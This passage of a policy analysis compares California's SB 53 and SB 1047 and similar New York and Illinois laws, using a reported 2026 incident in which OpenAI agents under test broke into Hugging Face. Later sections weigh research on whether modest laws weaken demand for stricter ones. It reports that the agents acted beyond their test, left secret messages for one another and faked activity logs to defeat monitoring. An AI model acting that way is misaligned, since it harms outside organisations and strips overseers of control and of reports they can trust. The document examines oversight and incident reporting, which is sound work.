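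OpenAI's disclosure led to others. Anthropic's Kyla Guru testified at a hearing on August 10 that her company then reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems after someone mistakenly connected a test to the internet (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Meta later disclosed incidents too, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

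This is good evidence that disclosure can reveal more than the original event, but weak evidence for SB 53, because the state didn't require these disclosures. KQED raised the worry that other companies may have had similar failures and decided not to mention them.

### Comparing the definitions

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Scott Wiener later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Whether he is right depends on a few words in each bill's definition of a reportable incident.

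SB 53's definition is now the standard one. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four categories in the same words. The table therefore compares that shared definition with the one the California Legislature passed in SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, and Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
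| Condition for every incident | It "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" | None, but each category has its own condition |
| Model acting on its own | "Behavior other than at the request of a user" | Loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" |
| Failed safeguards | "Critical failure of technical or administrative controls" | No separate category |
| Deception | No separate category | Deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
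| Model weights | Theft, misuse, accidental release, unauthorised access or escape | Unauthorised access, changes or theft "that results in death or bodily injury" |
| Serious harm | Unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable critical harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass |
| Deadline | 72 hours from learning of the incident or having a reasonable belief that it occurred | California: 15 days from discovery; New York and Illinois: 72 hours from having a reasonable belief |

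The biggest difference is that SB 1047 would have required reports of dangerous failures even when they did little damage. Under the later laws, a model that escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company doesn't fall under the loss-of-control category unless someone is injured or killed.

### Whether SB 53 really left the incident out

The deception category is the strongest reason to question the state's conclusion because it doesn't require an injury. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. About 1,200 agents found the messages, and 700 joined the attack. Faking the logs looks like an attempt to defeat the developer's monitoring.

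SB 53's exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies only to deception, and only in an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to test hacking, so the exclusion may not apply if "this behavior" means deceiving the developer.

Someone arguing for a report would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face was far smaller than a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Still, an autonomous cyberattack is one of the routes to catastrophe that the act lists, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out while hiding some of their actions. A court could reasonably decide either way.

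Snow testified before METR's findings came out in late August, so his office may not have known about the faked logs. The legislators at the hearing also had an incomplete briefing paper, which described the reporting duty as covering death, injury and damage of more than $1 billion but left out deception.

The office later told Mission Local that the law's purpose was not to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That limit is sensible, because companies face attempted intrusions constantly and reports about stolen passwords could overwhelm a small state office. But in this case a company's own models did the hacking, without anyone telling them to leave the test. Legislators could require companies to report such events without making them report every ordinary breach.

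Requiring reports only when someone is hurt also defeats much of the purpose of reporting. Suppose developers have twenty serious containment failures a year, and one in a thousand injures someone. A law limited to injuries would produce one report every fifty years on average, compared with twenty a year under a law covering all the failures. In SB 53's findings, legislators wrote that they wanted prompt information about "ongoing and emerging risks". Shen and colleagues describe this mismatch between purpose and required information.

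### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Wiener is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the incident under SB 1047. The agents did something nobody had asked them to do, and the controls that should have contained them failed. SB 1047 had no exception for evaluations, and it covered models that a developer used only internally. Its compute and cost thresholds would probably have included OpenAI's most capable models.

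An incident had to increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that the break-in only revealed an existing danger, since the models were just as capable the day before. The New York State Senate's original RAISE bill covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so revealing the danger would have been enough.

Models often do things their users didn't ask for, and SB 1047's broad wording would have left developers to decide which of these actions showed a greater risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A cautious company might have reported hundreds of minor failures, while a less cautious one reported none.

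New York lost its broader list of reportable incidents when Hochul replaced the RAISE Act's text with language from SB 53. Legislators recovered the 72-hour deadline but not the list. Losing the list is better evidence of crowding out than losing the release ban, which Hochul might have rejected anyway. A wider reporting duty wouldn't have stopped any company from releasing a model, so she seems more likely to have accepted one if she hadn't had California's text to copy, though this is a guess.

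The July 2025 draft of SB 53 might also have covered the break-in, because it still included loss of control that damaged property. It is debatable whether an intrusion that Hugging Face had to clean up counts as property damage, but OpenAI would have had a much harder time ignoring the question. Wiener's September amendments, according to California State Assembly staff, limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Reformers could therefore have closed this gap by keeping one category of a modest disclosure bill, without passing all of SB 1047.

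### Reporting an incident is different from preventing it

SB 1047's reporting duty had no separate start date, so it would have taken effect on January 1, 2025, as new California laws normally do, and would have been in force for eighteen months by July 2026. But a report about the July attack would probably have given officials little information that the public didn't soon get. OpenAI identified its own part in the attack only days before its public statement, so a report within 72 hours would have arrived at about the same time as the statement.

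Earlier reports might have mattered more. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. If that activity involved a failure of controls and OpenAI recognised it as one, SB 1047 could have required a report weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General could then have asked what OpenAI was changing before it ran more tests.

SB 1047's other duties would have been less likely to prevent the attack. The bill banned unreasonably risky use but exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was evaluating its models. Someone could argue that running this test without better containment was unreasonable. But the bill mainly aimed to prevent mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, so a company could have complied and still had a smaller failure like this one.

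The shutdown requirement would have helped only if OpenAI had realised that its models were attacking someone, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion first. SB 1047 also required cybersecurity protections before training began, but those mainly covered misuse or theft of a model by outsiders, whereas here the model itself got out.

Audits might have helped more, because an auditor could have asked how OpenAI contained its tests and who monitored them. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let California start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to do more to guard against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated "very roughly" that the bill would have advanced state AI policy by about two years.

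Those claims are plausible in the longer term, but SB 1047 would have required annual audits only from January 1, 2026, so OpenAI might not have finished its first one by July. California would not have had to issue binding audit rules until January 1, 2027. An auditor also might not have found the previously unknown flaw that the models used. The duty of care and the threat of penalties could still have made OpenAI more careful, though nobody can say how much.

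Wiener had reasons to emphasise the difference between his two bills. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, and that he had worked with Newsom to produce a bill the governor would sign. By September, when he told Mission Local that SB 1047's critics had been wrong, he was running for Congress with AI safety as one of his issues. His two statements are compatible, since SB 53 can be useful without covering this incident. But the fact that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in doesn't show that Newsom's veto caused it.

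### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI chose to admit researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and investigated seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

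The investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They learned a great deal about what the agents did. But legislators considering a stronger law also need to know whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions and responded properly to early warnings, and OpenAI had kept those questions out of the investigation.

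Goyal and colleagues tested how much auditors gain from three resources: access to a model's internal calculations, the number of questions they can ask it, and computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave them different amounts of each.

- To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, asking more questions and using more computing power helped more than seeing the model's internals.
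- To detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for another, internal access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, seeing the first available layer of internal calculations made the biggest difference, while more data and computing power helped modestly.

More internal access didn't always help auditors catch kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, although more computing power did. These were simplified audits, and two of the three used small models built for the experiment. An investigation of a real break-in also needs logs and interviews with staff. But the results suggest that a law should match an auditor's resources to the question. Access to a company's documents may be enough to check whether it followed its procedures, but may not reveal whether a model is deceiving its developer.

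Illinois will give auditors a legal right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents. The law doesn't expressly guarantee that they can run their own tests or have the computing power to do so. Developers may make them read documents on site and restrict their notes. The mandatory audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would see how the company planned to identify incidents, but wouldn't necessarily have to check whether it had reported them all.

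SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General request the auditor's unredacted report, whereas Illinois officials have a right only to a redacted one. Redactions protect real secrets, but they also make it harder for officials to tell whether a company has hidden an embarrassing failure.

### What California did next

Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin, who chaired the August 10 hearing, said the committees had scheduled it before news of the break-in appeared, but they used it to question OpenAI, Anthropic and state officials. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

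SB 53 made this scrutiny easier. Legislators could ask an official whether the incident met a legal threshold, and his answer showed where the law was narrow. Without SB 53, California would have had no frontier reporting rule to criticise and no office responsible for explaining it. A weak law can therefore help people argue for a stronger one, even when it fails to produce a report.

When Mission Local asked about concerns over Newsom's SB 1047 veto, his spokesperson Tara Gallegos replied that the question ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". If weak laws block stronger ones, we would expect officials to point to the existing law this way. But Gallegos was defending Newsom's record to a journalist, and he had no bill to strengthen SB 53 before him, so her reply doesn't show that he would have refused one.

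On the day of the hearing, Newsom announced a programme to help public agencies defend themselves against AI cyberattacks, which addresses part of the danger without placing new duties on developers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI, which could matter more because only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. Even if he agrees that OpenAI didn't have to report the incident, he could examine whether it followed its published safety framework or made misleading statements about its risks.

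According to the technology writer Goryachev, OpenAI asked legislators on August 22 to strengthen SB 53. It proposed monitoring models during training and evaluation and strengthening cybersecurity throughout development. The legislative session ended nine days later. In September, Newsom signed the laws on voluntary audits and auditor registration, but neither widened SB 53's definition of an incident. In Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, published that November, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still needed better information on serious incidents.

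### SB 53's yearly review

SB 53 provides for updates, as Gallegos said, but the update process doesn't cover the definition that left out the Hugging Face attack. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider outside advice, standards elsewhere, and whether companies can easily tell if the law applies to them.

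These definitions determine which models and companies the law covers. OpenAI was already covered, so changing the definitions wouldn't have required it to report the break-in. The department could also comment on incident reporting, but the act doesn't require it to. The Office of Emergency Services, which knows the most about the incident, must send legislators totals but has no duty to recommend changes.

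The Attorney General's rulemaking power, which Wiener removed in September 2025, would have let California bring new companies under the law without another vote. That could matter if smaller companies learn to build dangerous models. But as California State Assembly staff described it that July, the power applied to the definition of a "large developer", so it wouldn't have let the Attorney General widen the definition of an incident either.

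New York has more room to respond because its new AI office can consider extra reporting requirements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). The office might use that power to ask companies about containment failures that injure nobody. A company could object that the office was rewriting the legislature's definition, so the power may have limits. But officials could try this without waiting for a new law.

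New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also requires the New York office to include any recommended changes to the law in its annual report, starting in 2028. Illinois requires the same from 2029. Those reports would give legislators a formal reason to revisit the definition. Neither state's reporting rules were in force during the July attack. New York's rules and most of Illinois's begin on January 1, 2027, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

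### The compliance record so far

The public has little evidence of how well companies have followed SB 53. Companies publish their frameworks, but incident reports and assessments of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. Large developers must send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the emergency office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. OpenAI may have told the state about its containment problems in one of these summaries, but legislators and the public have no right to see them.

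Neither Mission Local nor the legislative briefing paper mentions a penalty under SB 53. That could mean companies are complying, officials haven't found violations, or the definitions exclude most of the serious failures. Bonta's investigation might help distinguish between these explanations if he publishes his findings.

The first official totals of critical safety incidents are due in January 2027. They will cover only incidents that the emergency office has reviewed and found to meet the definition, so they may omit the attack on Hugging Face. A legislator who read only those totals could conclude that there were few serious incidents in 2026. Legislators could fix this by requiring a report whenever a frontier model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer systems, including during a test, even if no one is hurt.

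## Whether a small measure weakens demand for a larger one

A legislator who sees a low official count of AI incidents may decide that SB 53 is enough. Voters could decide the same just because they have heard that California has an AI safety law. If people ask for less once someone seems to be handling a problem, politicians have less reason to pass a stricter law. Politicians can also point to the existing law when critics complain, as Newsom's office has done.

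The agenda-setter model leaves out a law's effect on demand for regulation because it treats the governor's ideal as fixed. In the model, the strongest law a governor would sign is 2*g* − *s*, where *g* is the governor's ideal and *s* is the current law. With an ideal of 3.4 and a current law rated 3, the limit is 3.8. If the current law made voters complacent and the governor's ideal fell to 2.9, the limit would fall to 2.8, so no stronger law could pass. If it instead won new supporters for regulation and the ideal rose to 4.4, the limit would rise to 5.8. A fairly small change in demand could therefore determine whether a stronger law is possible.

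Researchers have looked for complacency mainly in environmental policy, and their results conflict.

### A green nudge and a carbon tax

In six experiments published in 2019, three behavioural scientists tested whether a cheap policy reduces support for an expensive one. The cheap policy was a "nudge", which steers people without forbidding anything. In this case, electricity companies would put households on a renewable energy plan unless the households opted out. The expensive policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

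In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Seventy percent of the first group adopted the tax, but only 55 percent of the second group did.

The table shows this result and the main follow-ups. In the last two rows, everyone considered both policies, and the comparison is between those who decided on the tax first and those who decided on the nudge first.

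| Experiment | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first test, 401 people | 72% | 63% |
| Tax described as raising everyday prices, 399 people | 46% | 38% |
| Same description in a later experiment, 402 people | 45% | 26% |
| Same description, but with a nudge about pensions, 400 people | 44% | 44% |
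| Order of decisions varied, 409 people | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The pension nudge made no difference to support for the tax, which suggests that people saw the green nudge as a partial answer to the same problem and weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. About 86 percent of people supported the green nudge whether or not they had considered the tax first. Newsom's "false sense of security" objection was to the stronger bill, but in these experiments only the weaker measure reduced support for the other.

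The public policy graduates are the most relevant group for legislation, because more than half of those surveyed had worked in jobs that influenced public policy. They showed the effect despite their training. Their support for a higher social security tax was also lower when they had considered a pension nudge (54 percent) than when they had not (64 percent), though chance could explain the difference.

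Chance could also explain the drops of eight or nine points in the second and third rows. Those experiments had about 200 people in each group, and reliably detecting a drop of that size would take 500 to 600. The results are also consistent with a real but modest effect, which the larger drops elsewhere make more likely. However, all the choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to pay the tax, and no lobbyist or party leader tried to change anyone's mind.

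### People who think they have done enough

Seth Werfel found a similar effect when people thought about their own behaviour. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan encouraged households to save electricity. Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there and gave half of them a checklist of energy-saving actions to tick. Those who got the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017).

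Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't received it the first time. Compared with their earlier answers, opposition to government action grew most among those who ticked the most boxes. His explanation was that the survey made people feel they had done enough, so the government shouldn't make them do more. He also tested whether they opposed the tax because they felt morally good about themselves, but the results were inconclusive.

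He also found that a checklist with only one very easy action had no effect, so a law like SB 53 may have to look substantial before it satisfies anyone. Ticking a box to say that recycling was important did reduce support for the tax, and the effect was largest among people who said they cared most about the environment. If AI policy works the same way, SB 53 would weaken demand most among the people who would otherwise campaign for a stricter law.

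But SB 53 requires no personal sacrifice. A Japanese household that had turned off its air conditioning could feel entitled to refuse a tax, while a Californian who has only read about safety frameworks would have less reason to feel entitled to refuse an audit requirement for OpenAI.

### When companies regulate themselves

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, studied a situation closer to AI regulation, in which companies restrain their own behaviour. In experiments, they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes that companies had joined. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules.

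The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. That makes sense, because a voluntary programme leaves an obvious gap if the worst polluter stays out. SB 53 resembles this case because it covers all large frontier developers. But it is a law, not a voluntary programme, so people might credit the government instead of the companies and expect it to regulate further.

In a 2019 article for Stanford GSB, Malhotra also described how a company may do more than the law requires to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that stricter rules are unnecessary. His examples include the e-cigarette maker JUUL, which restricted sales of sweet and fruity flavours to prevent tougher measures such as a ban on all sales in shops.

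Voluntary restraint can strengthen demand for regulation if it reveals a danger. Anthropic limited access to Mythos more than any law required, but this didn't reassure the Trump administration, which began to consider reviewing models before release. The government had learned something new from Anthropic's decision about what the model could do, whereas JUUL's customers already knew what it sold.

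A disclosure law such as SB 53 may reassure people because it exists, while the information it produces may alarm them. So far the law has done more to reassure the public than to alarm it, because incident reports are confidential and California didn't require one for the attack on Hugging Face.

### When the effect shrinks or disappears

Complacency seems to depend partly on people overrating the small measure. In the carbon tax experiments, participants generally thought, wrongly, that the nudge would cut pollution about as much as the tax. In the last experiment, 70 percent supported the tax when they considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. Support rose to 72 percent among people who were told that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, and to 73 percent among people who were told that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes.

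Support for the nudge stayed at about 80 percent throughout, which suggests that reformers can describe the limits of a modest law without turning people against it. For example, a campaigner could say that SB 53 makes companies publish their safety plans but doesn't require anyone to check them. A politician who calls the law a complete answer to frontier risk may make the next law harder to pass.

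The effect also depends on who pays for the larger measure. *Moderating spillover* (2021) reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy. It did so only when the policy's costs fell on individuals instead of industry and people hadn't connected their behaviour to their values or identity. When they had, support rose, even for a carbon tax that would cost them money.

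Probably the best reason to doubt that the carbon tax results apply to AI is that few voters would notice the cost of an audit that OpenAI paid for itself. A tax on heating and petrol hurts voters directly, so they have a motive to believe that something cheaper will do. Opponents of strict AI laws argue that regulation would mean losing jobs, useful products or the lead over China. If voters accept those arguments, they will expect an AI safety law to hurt them, much as a carbon tax does, and a smaller measure will become more tempting.

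Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, looked for crowding out in Iran and Australia and did not find it. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each rated ten ways to cut emissions, which were mostly lifestyle changes, mostly government policies, or an equal mix. In the second, 624 Australians either rated eight energy measures, all of one type, or took a science quiz. Participants supported government action to much the same extent whatever they had seen, and they saw little conflict between lifestyle changes and government policies.

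With about 200 people in each group, the second experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in the carbon tax studies, but could have missed a smaller one. The task was also different, because people rated a list of ideas and weren't offered an easy policy as an alternative to a hard one. So these results count against the idea that merely hearing about small solutions makes people complacent, but they are weaker evidence about how a governor would choose between a mild bill and a strict one.

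Ghasemi and colleagues were partly responding to *Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, which argues that small measures weaken demand for larger ones by diverting attention. In five experiments, people who had seen measures aimed at individuals proposed more such measures and assigned governments less responsibility. On this account, a small measure can displace a larger one without satisfying anybody, because people only have time to think about so much. Something similar may have happened at California's August 2026 hearing, where legislators spent time on SB 53's reporting threshold, though that discussion also exposed a gap in the law.

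### How to test this for AI laws

None of these experiments concerned AI, but a direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign voters to three groups and ask them all whether they support mandatory audits of frontier developers. Before answering, the first group would read nothing about existing law, the second a short description of SB 53, and the third the same description plus a list of what SB 53 leaves out.

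If the second group supported audits less than the first, SB 53 would have reduced demand for them. If support recovered in the third group, better information could reverse that effect. Detecting a fall in support from 60 to 52 percent would take about 600 people per group, or 1,800 in all, which a university or advocacy group could afford. A smaller version with legislative staff would be harder to organise but more useful, because staff know more about existing law and have more influence over new laws.

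Even a clear fall in support for audits might have little political effect if support started high. A legislator might not notice a fall from 75 to 67 percent, which leaves a large majority in favour, but a fall from 54 to 46 percent could matter a lot. Many voters have probably never heard of SB 53, so an experiment that tells them about it would overstate how much complacency the law causes in practice.

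### Early climate policies that made later ones easier

Climate policy also provides the main evidence for the opposite view. Economists have long recommended putting a price on carbon emissions, but in 2016 only about 13 percent of the world's emissions had one. Governments had more often started with subsidies and technology standards. Some supporters of carbon pricing feared that these policies would crowd it out.

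Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, argue that early policies in California and the European Union made stricter ones easier to adopt. Support for clean energy created companies that profited from cutting emissions and wanted more climate policy. It also made the technology cheaper, so stricter rules cost less. But Meckling and his coauthors warn that companies can make excessive profits from such policies and that governments can get locked into them.

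Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues turned this into a more general theory in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), which they later published as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). They identify four barriers to strict climate policy and suggest choosing early policies that lower them. The last column of the table applies their theory to AI.

| Barrier to a stricter policy | How an early climate policy can lower it | Closest equivalent in state AI laws |
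|---|---|---|
| High cost | Producing more clean technology makes it cheaper | Developers learn to document and test models in standard ways |
| Strong opponents and few supporters with money at stake | New clean-energy companies lobby for more | Illinois's audits create customers for auditing firms |
| Weak institutions | Agencies gain staff and experience | New York's AI office and California's register of auditors |
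| Competitors elsewhere avoid the rules | Other governments adopt them too | New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definitions |

SB 53 does best on the last barrier and worst on the second. It pays nobody and creates almost no business that would grow if California passed a stricter law. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) argues that the first climate policies should mainly build new interest groups, because established companies are powerful and have a lot to lose. If that is right, SB 53 has a serious weakness. *Laying Green Groundwork* (Driscoll, 2025) similarly recommends "carrots", such as public investment, before "sticks", such as taxes. SB 53's only carrot is a plan for a public computing cluster, and the researchers who might use it have no particular reason to campaign for audits.

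Illinois's audit requirement fits the theory better. Firms that train staff to audit frontier developers will want the requirement to stay in force and spread to other states, but they may not want it to become stricter. An auditor earns a fee for checking a company against its own framework, and might resist a rule that made it liable for missing a danger. Meckling and colleagues worry about excessive profits of this kind.

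Cost is another important difference. Pahle and colleagues note that climate policies often cost little at first and more as they get stricter, which can break up the coalition that supported the early ones. SB 53 was cheap for companies that already published safety frameworks, so their support for it doesn't show that they would accept a release ban, which could cost them billions in delayed sales. Solar panels got cheaper as factories made more of them, but there is no obvious reason why delaying a profitable model should get cheaper over time.

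Pahle and colleagues also caution that, to show that one policy led to a stricter one, a researcher has to identify a barrier to the stricter policy, explain how the first policy helped to overcome it, and show that the stricter policy followed as a result. In Illinois, the barrier might have been companies' fear of conflicting state rules, which SB 53 reduced by providing a template. A stricter law did follow, but legislators there already had audits in mind, so the link is plausible but unproven.

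They also take lock-in seriously, and quote the political scientist Paul Pierson's warning that an arrangement can persist even though a rejected alternative would have worked better. Pierson thought governments rarely jump straight to a better policy. More often they escape lock-in by learning that the current policy is failing, which requires someone to monitor it. The confidentiality of incident reports under SB 53 is therefore a political problem as well as a safety one.

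The climate study covers California and Germany because both were leaders in climate policy. That criterion would exclude places where a weak early policy satisfied everyone and nothing followed. So these cases show that modest laws can prepare the way for strict ones, but not how often they do.

### Demand since SB 53

Politicians have asked for much more frontier regulation since SB 53 passed than before. Illinois passed a law requiring audits, members of Congress proposed letting the federal government suspend a model, and senators discussed a duty of care. If SB 53 made people complacent, other events outweighed that effect, most likely Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face.

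A rise in demand for stronger rules after SB 53 doesn't prove that the law had no effect, since demand might have risen further without it. Suppose support for mandatory audits rose from 60 to 66 percent in California between 2025 and 2026, but from 60 to 72 percent in similar states with no frontier law. SB 53 might then have left support in California six points lower than it would otherwise have been. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the same question in the same places before and after the law passed. A single poll, such as Secure AI's poll on liability in Illinois, can't show a change.

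Politicians' explanations offer some further evidence. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 and called the dangers it addressed "hypothetical". After the 2026 attack, Mission Local asked them about the letter. Most declined to comment or didn't reply, but Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna's reason was that the federal government should do the regulating. He didn't argue that SB 53 had made a stricter state law unnecessary, as a politician might if the smaller law had satisfied him.

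Khanna blames the OpenAI attack on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and wants a federal institute to regulate it. His proposal shows that alarm can lead people away from architecture-neutral rules.

Others want more than either California bill provides. On September 3, 2026, Wiener, Bores and other legislators called for frontier companies to slow down AI development. Mission Local also reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown. Wiener and Bores evidently still wanted more after the modest laws they wrote had passed. Their continued demand is weaker evidence about ordinary voters, because both men had wanted stronger laws from the start.

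### Why companies support modest laws

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, supported Illinois's audit requirement in 2026 and asked California to strengthen SB 53 that August. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support and backed both SB 53 and the Illinois law. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan includes outside testing and government power to block risky training, which no state has enacted. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

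Regulatory capture usually means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. One way to do this is to support weak rules in order to avoid strict ones, as the tobacco companies did when they lobbied for a mild warning label. Another, nearly opposite, way is to support strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If Anthropic wants expensive testing because it would hold back its rivals, it is using the second strategy, and Sacks's accusation is not evidence that modest laws crowd out strict ones.

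The accusation isn't absurd, since a leading company could benefit if the government slowed its competitors. But rules that apply only to frontier developers would spare most start-ups, and government power to block training would threaten Anthropic's own next model. A company trying only to protect its market could find a safer way. Amodei may believe what he says about the danger even if his plan would also help Anthropic commercially. Voters have more reason to care about whether the rules would work than about his motives.

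The suspicion that companies use modest laws to avoid stronger measures is more plausible for some of OpenAI's positions. It asked California to accept compliance with federal and international frameworks, and it supported an Illinois bill that would have given companies protection from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure. Both would have made disclosure a substitute for something stronger. Its support for the Illinois audit is evidence against the suspicion, although the audit was modest and OpenAI may have been hoping for similar laws in other states.

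Public statements are weak evidence of motive, particularly when a company gives up nothing by making them. OpenAI's August request came when California's legislators had little time left to pass anything. Suppose a company is equally likely to sincerely want a stronger law or to be only protecting its reputation. A sincere company might make such a request 80 percent of the time, and one protecting its reputation might do so 60 percent of the time. The request should then raise our estimate that the company is sincere only from 50 to 57 percent.

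An insincere company would be far less likely to support a strict bill if it were close to passing, perhaps doing so 10 percent of the time. Support at that point should raise the estimated probability that the company is sincere to 89 percent. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company's position on a bill with enough votes to pass is much stronger evidence of its sincerity than an open letter or a plan for Congress.

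Internal documents would be even better evidence. Lawsuits revealed much of what tobacco companies thought, and an email recommending SB 53 as a way to stop audits would settle the question for the company that wrote it. Without documents, researchers could check whether a company supports modest bills only when a strict one has a real chance of passing, and whether it conditions that support on preemption or a liability shield. They could also check whether its lobbyists cite SB 53 as a reason to reject the next bill. California's 2027 session should offer a good test if a legislator proposes mandatory audits or a wider duty to report incidents, and OpenAI has to take a position while the bill can still pass.
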